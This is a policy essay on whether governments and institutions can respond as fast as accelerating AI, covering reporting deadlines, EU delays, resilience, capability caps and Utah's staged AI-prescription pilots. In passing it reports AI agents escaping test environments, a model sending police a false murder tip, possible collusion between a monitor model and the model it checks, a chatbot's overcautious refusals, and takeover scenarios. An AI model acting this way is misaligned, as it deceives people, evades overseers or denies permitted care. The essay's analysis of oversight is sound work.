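Officials who keep such a record still need time to read and act on it. People who expect a critical threshold doubt that there would be enough time, because laws, safety tests and elections proceed at human speed. Optimists reply that AI will speed up the response along with the danger. Neither side has to assume a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The dispute is mainly about control of AI, but also about concentration of power, because courts and parliaments that fall far behind cannot restrain whoever has the best AI.

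### Relative speed

The optimistic argument is that what matters is how fast protection arrives compared with harm, not the absolute pace of AI. A model that helps a criminal find a flaw in a program also helps the owner find and repair it. Other models can monitor AI systems, draft regulations and advise ministers. If AI sped up every step on both sides by the same factor, whichever side was ahead would still be ahead.

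Chan and colleagues accept part of this. They think AI could speed up safety research and help society adapt. AI may also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would leave more time to respond.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that if every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. But it argues that the speedup would be uneven, because people would not think, learn or negotiate any faster and many institutions run on fixed schedules. The paper compares a tenfold acceleration to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

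A simple model shows why equal help can have unequal effects. Suppose a new weapon and the protection against it both need research, which AI makes s times as fast, and then physical work, which AI does not speed up. If both sides start at the same time, protection arrives first when:

Research on protection ÷ s + time to install it < research on the weapon ÷ s + time to use it

Suppose the weapon takes twelve months of research and one month to use, while protection takes six months of research and six to install. Without AI, protection is ready after twelve months, a month before the weapon strikes. If research becomes ten times as fast, the weapon strikes after 2.2 months, but protection isn't ready until 6.6. The weapon comes first once research is more than 20 percent faster. As research speeds up further, the time it takes approaches zero and only the physical work matters. Acceleration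 would help the defenders if protection had the shorter physical stage, so the optimistic argument holds in some fields but not in others.

Political decisions include a stage that is hard to shorten, in which somebody has to understand the choice. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide in twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". AI advisers could have set out the options in minutes, but the president would still have had to decide which advice to believe.

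### Cybersecurity, biology and oversight

Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to be best matched in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, where both could move at the speed of AI. Even there, they note, human procedures can slow defenders. A software company might find a flaw and release a fix within an hour, but a hospital still has to check that the fix works with its equipment and choose a time to restart its computers. Meanwhile, attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw was.

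A hospital that installs updates every thirty days is safe if attackers need two months to turn a published fix into an attack. If AI lets them do it in a day, the hospital is exposed for about two weeks on average after each fix comes out. It could close that gap by letting AI test and install the updates, but it would then be handing another decision to AI.

In biology the mismatch is much worse. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each recipient. An outbreak that starts with ten people and doubles every five days would infect about ten million people in a hundred days. If a vaccine took that long to make and deliver, it would arrive too late for them, even if AI had designed it on the first day. Chan and colleagues add that the order of advances also matters, because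 models that can help with biological weapons might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

People can put some biological defences in place before an outbreak begins, so these defences do not have to be fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists germ-killing ultraviolet lights for indoor spaces, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that track new pathogens. If such measures slowed the imaginary outbreak so that it doubled every ten days, about ten thousand people would be infected by day one hundred, a thousandth as many as without them. Improving vaccine design could not achieve this, because the example already assumes that design takes no time.

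Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults in AI systems. AI could do more of the checking, but nobody yet knows how to make this reliable, and recent models have become harder to oversee. During 2026, agents built by leading AI companies left their test environments and reached real systems on several occasions. A company can usually assume that its security software is not helping an attacker, but an overseer who uses one AI model to check another cannot safely assume that the first is not helping the second, especially if the two had similar training.

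### How long institutions take

California requires developers of the most advanced AI to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both deadlines are much shorter than the three months it has recently taken for the length of tasks AI can complete to double, but developers can only report incidents they have noticed.

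On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays reports that the company took more than two months to find out. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the tip. The harm was slight because a spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives (Associated Press, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). The tip would probably not have counted as a critical incident in either state, but the delay in noticing it was more than four times California's reporting period.

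Lawmaking takes longer. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems. One group of these duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The table compares such delays with the pace of AI. The last column shows how much progress AI would make during each delay if it advanced ten times as fast, expressed as the time that progress would take at today's pace.

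| Response | Time | Rise in task length at today's pace | Progress at ten times today's pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours | 2% | 1 month |
| California's reporting deadline | 15 days | 12% | 5 months |
| Anthropic's notice to Philadelphia police | 81 days | 85% | 27 months |
| Utah's trial of AI prescriptions for acne | 1 year | 16-fold | 10 years |
| The EU's postponement | 16 months | 40-fold | 13 years |

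The EU's delay spans about five doublings. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google is one of the researchers who expect a society of many AI systems and no single ruler. But he wrote in August that AI is advancing faster than democracies, economies and legal systems were designed to handle, Axios reported.

The table makes institutions look somewhat worse than they are. Task length does not measure danger, and a good rule need not change whenever AI improves. A legal right to appeal to a human official is as useful when a model can work for a week as when it can work for an hour. Rules that name particular abilities or methods go out of date much faster. The last column also assumes a tenfold acceleration, which sceptics doubt.

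### Resilience first

People who worry about the gap have proposed several remedies. Some depend on learning from experience, so they need gradual progress, while others could also help in a takeoff that lasts only months.

| Proposal | If progress stays gradual | If takeoff lasts months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience | Society can improve it after each failure | Only defences already in place help |
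| Visibility into AI research | Governments can adjust rules as data arrive | Helps if governments have agreed on a response |
| Limits on rising capability | Seldom needed | Could slow the takeoff, if enforceable from the start |
| AI tools for public bodies | Staff can learn to use and check them | Helps only staff who already have them |
| Staged autonomy | Works well | Too slow to keep up with new models |
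| Early preparation | Useful, though some of it is wasted | Most other measures depend on it |

Kapoor and colleagues give priority to resilience, which they call the most neglected defence today. They want a broad set of defences, and making AI models behave as intended is only one of them. They expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, one company's careful training will not protect people from another company's model, and keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands will not work for long. Stronger hospitals, power grids and computer networks would help no matter who built the AI that caused the harm.

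One objection is that if organisations are slow to change, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, they are also slow to become resilient. It takes years to fit new ventilation in schools or train hospital staff to work without computers. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that AI's slow spread provides those years. It does for harms that depend on people adopting AI, such as bad automated decisions, but not for an engineered virus or a computer break-in, which can hurt people who have never used AI.

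Resilience also helps less against an opponent that adapts. Stockpiled masks work against many viruses, but a superintelligence that wanted to defeat humanity could look for whatever people had not prepared for. Recovery requires that enough people and institutions survive and remain free to act. Resilience therefore works well against accidents, crime and limited attacks in either kind of takeoff, but poorly against an actor with a decisive strategic advantage.

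### Visibility and limits

Chan and colleagues want governments to see what happens inside AI companies before the public does. Existing reporting laws, they write, do not properly cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify what to measure. They suggest that companies send governments and outside auditors standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, how the work is supervised, and what incidents occur. Governments could go further and require independent tests before a company uses a new model internally, or place auditors inside companies. One precedent they cite is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

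Knowing about AI progress does not by itself slow it down. If progress were ten times faster than it is today, a quarterly report would cover what now takes two and a half years. METR's work at Anthropic showed that outsiders can learn a great deal and still be unable to publish the most important parts. Reports to a government could be kept private, which would ease companies' worries about helping their rivals, but citizens would then have to trust officials to act on the reports.

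An agreed trigger could lead people to act on the information they have. If every advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes a clear starting point, such as the moment when AI has automated half of the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's data show that whether this point has been reached depends heavily on how it is defined. The company had passed one half by May 2026 when measured by share of approved code, but in August it was only about halfway to that mark when measured by share of research work done with only high-level supervision. A trigger is useful only if the parties agree on the measure before anyone has an interest in interpreting it a particular way.

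Governments could also limit how fast AI capability rises. Chan and colleagues suggest considering a cap on the increase within a given period, along with ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. At today's pace, ten doublings in task length, or about a thousandfold increase, would take thirty months. At ten times that pace, the same increase would take three months. A cap at today's pace would keep it at thirty months, so measures that need gradual progress would remain possible. If sceptics are right and progress never accelerates much, the cap would seldom apply and would impose little burden apart from inspections.

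The objections are serious, though. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, a government could increase the concentration of power by holding back every company except a favoured one. Delay would also postpone cures. A country that capped its own companies could fall behind others, so the cap needs an international agreement and some way to verify compliance. The regulator would also need an agreed scale of capability, and different scales have already led to opposite conclusions about whether AI progress is accelerating. Building this system would take years, so it could slow a fast takeoff only if it existed before the takeoff began.

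*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a stranger way to reduce the peak speed, which is to speed up algorithmic progress now. This would use up some possible software improvements before AI could exploit them all at once. But if the room for improvement after full automation is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, as Davidson and Houlden assume, using up one of them in advance would leave at least five, so society would give up preparation time for a slightly shorter explosion.

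### AI tools for public bodies

If government is too slow, giving it the same tools as everyone else seems an obvious remedy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that British and American civil servants who work on sensitive matters cannot easily use the strongest public models. It recommends changing the purchasing rules, signing confidentiality agreements with developers and training staff now. Chan and colleagues also want tools that help the branches of government check one another, and want citizens to have enough access to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

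AI could help people work faster and also help them agree. In one experiment that the Forethought paper cites, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The paper also describes how AI negotiators for rival countries could exchange secrets, work out a deal, report only the deal and forget the rest. If both countries trusted the negotiators, they could reach agreements that neither would now risk discussing.

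However, a lack of good advice is not always what slows a government down. Leaders can already consult impartial experts, but as the paper points out, they often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology. Ministers who ignore unwelcome advice from economists may also ignore it from an AI model, or ask for a model that supports their views.

The opposite danger is that officials rely on AI too much. A ministry that responds faster because nobody reads the AI's drafts has kept pace by giving up control. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could also let a leader seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. A general who orders a coup today needs soldiers and clerks to go along with it. Using AI to explain and check is therefore less risky than letting it decide. In a fast takeoff, only officials who had already learned where their tools go wrong would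 benefit from them.

### Staged autonomy in Utah

Utah has tried to let AI make decisions while keeping the ability to stop it. Its Office of AI Policy, which the legislature created in May 2024, can change how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry to do this.

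In October 2026, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported, the state approved an AI system from the company Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, at prices from $4.99 a month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
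2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

The trial ends on 5 October 2027. The system can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. These limits probably protect patients more than the stages do, because rare mistakes are unlikely to show up in 100 cases. If the AI made one serious mistake per thousand prescriptions, and each patient received one prescription, the chance of seeing at least one such mistake would be 10 percent in the first stage and 39 percent in the second. That may be good enough for acne cream, but the stages would need far more patients to test medicines that can kill.

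An earlier Utah trial shows how slowly such stages can move. Since January 2026, a chatbot from Doctronic has handled renewals of about 190 common medicines, including psychiatric drugs. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the trial was still in its first stage after seven months. At the recent pace, the length of tasks AI can complete grows fivefold in that time.

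In the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed 91 percent of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. The physicians thought 31 percent of the chatbot's refusals were too cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has begun an independent review.

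The company says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, and that may be right. But a doctor sees an unnecessary refusal the same day, while harm from a bad renewal may take months to appear. A company that corrects only the mistakes it can already see will therefore tend to make the system less strict.

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of the medicines low risk but warns about scope creep. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she says people approve one use of AI and "pretty quickly" end up with far more of it in healthcare than they had planned. By October, five months after the first refill results came out, Utah had added three more pilots, for acne, refills by another company and pelvic floor therapy, though the last two had not started. Pilots are meant to be extended if they work, but one product's approval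 could become an argument for approving the next before anyone has finished testing the first.

By moving quickly, Utah also left out important people. The head of the state's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the refill programme from the news. None of the five AI specialists overseeing it was a doctor, according to ABC News' version of the story, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Eleven board members asked the state to halt the programme. The state kept it going but set up a joint working group, and Nolla worked with the medical board before launching the acne trial. So Utah corrected one mistake within a year, which is quick for a government.

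Other questions are taking longer to settle. Mello points out that it is unclear who is liable if the AI harms a patient, because courts have hardly dealt with such cases. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the acne system may count as a medical device that needs federal approval. For refills, the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

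Staged autonomy has a deeper problem if AI progress speeds up. The evidence from each stage applies only to the model the state tested. After a year at today's pace, much better models are available, so the state has to keep the old one, start the stages again or assume the new one is at least as safe. At ten times today's pace, a model would be badly out of date within weeks. A strict rule that every new model starts at the first stage would keep untested systems from prescribing, even in a fast takeoff. But the rule would not restrict a system inside an AI company, because that system needs no licence to act.

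### Preparing before the event

One argument for waiting is that if future AI is safe and far more capable, it could solve the other problems better than people can now, and if it is hostile, plans for medicine or property law will not matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports delaying some work. Searching for new drugs by hand has little value if AI is about to do it much faster, and the paper argues that preparing now for most questions about nanotechnology has limited value.

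It argues that waiting fails in other cases. People could use moderately advanced AI to seize a country before anyone had a superintelligence to stop them, and a superintelligence under their control would not restore the balance of power. Treaties, new institutions and training for officials take years, and better AI would not necessarily speed them up much. Politicians and company heads also stay in office for years, so whoever is in charge when a fast takeoff begins will probably still be in charge when it ends.

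Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are equally likely to reach superintelligence first, and the winner would control everything. Both may prefer a guaranteed half to a 50 percent chance of getting everything. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. The paper suggests that the United States and China could promise in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. One objection is that the winner could break the promise. The paper admits that making such commitments credible is very hard, and the AI tools that might enforce them do not yet exist.

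Forethought argues for preparing now because much of the preparation costs little if no intelligence explosion comes, whereas waiting for proof would mean starting too late. It compares this to buying home insurance before there is smoke under the kitchen door. A $1 billion programme that would prevent a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, for example, pays for itself on average if the chance of that loss is above 1 percent. Even Erdil, the more sceptical of the two forecasters in Patel's debate, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent.

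The comparison with insurance is limited because an insurer promises a definite payment, while nobody knows whether a particular treaty or stockpile would work against a danger that has never occurred. Even people who expect gradual progress can easily justify inexpensive measures, such as training officials or agreeing on what to measure. A strict cap on AI capability could delay medicines by years, so the case for it depends much more on how likely a fast takeoff is.

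Early rules can also be wrong and hard to change. The last major international agreement on outer space has remained practically unchanged for nearly sixty years. The paper gives this as a reason to influence the next one, which countries may negotiate by about 2027, but a bad agreement could last just as long. Utah's trials end on a set date unless the state renews them. Emergency rules for AI could have end dates too, though a date chosen for today's pace might arrive after the emergency was over. A rule that required a review whenever AI research passed an agreed level of automation would work at today's pace or a faster one.
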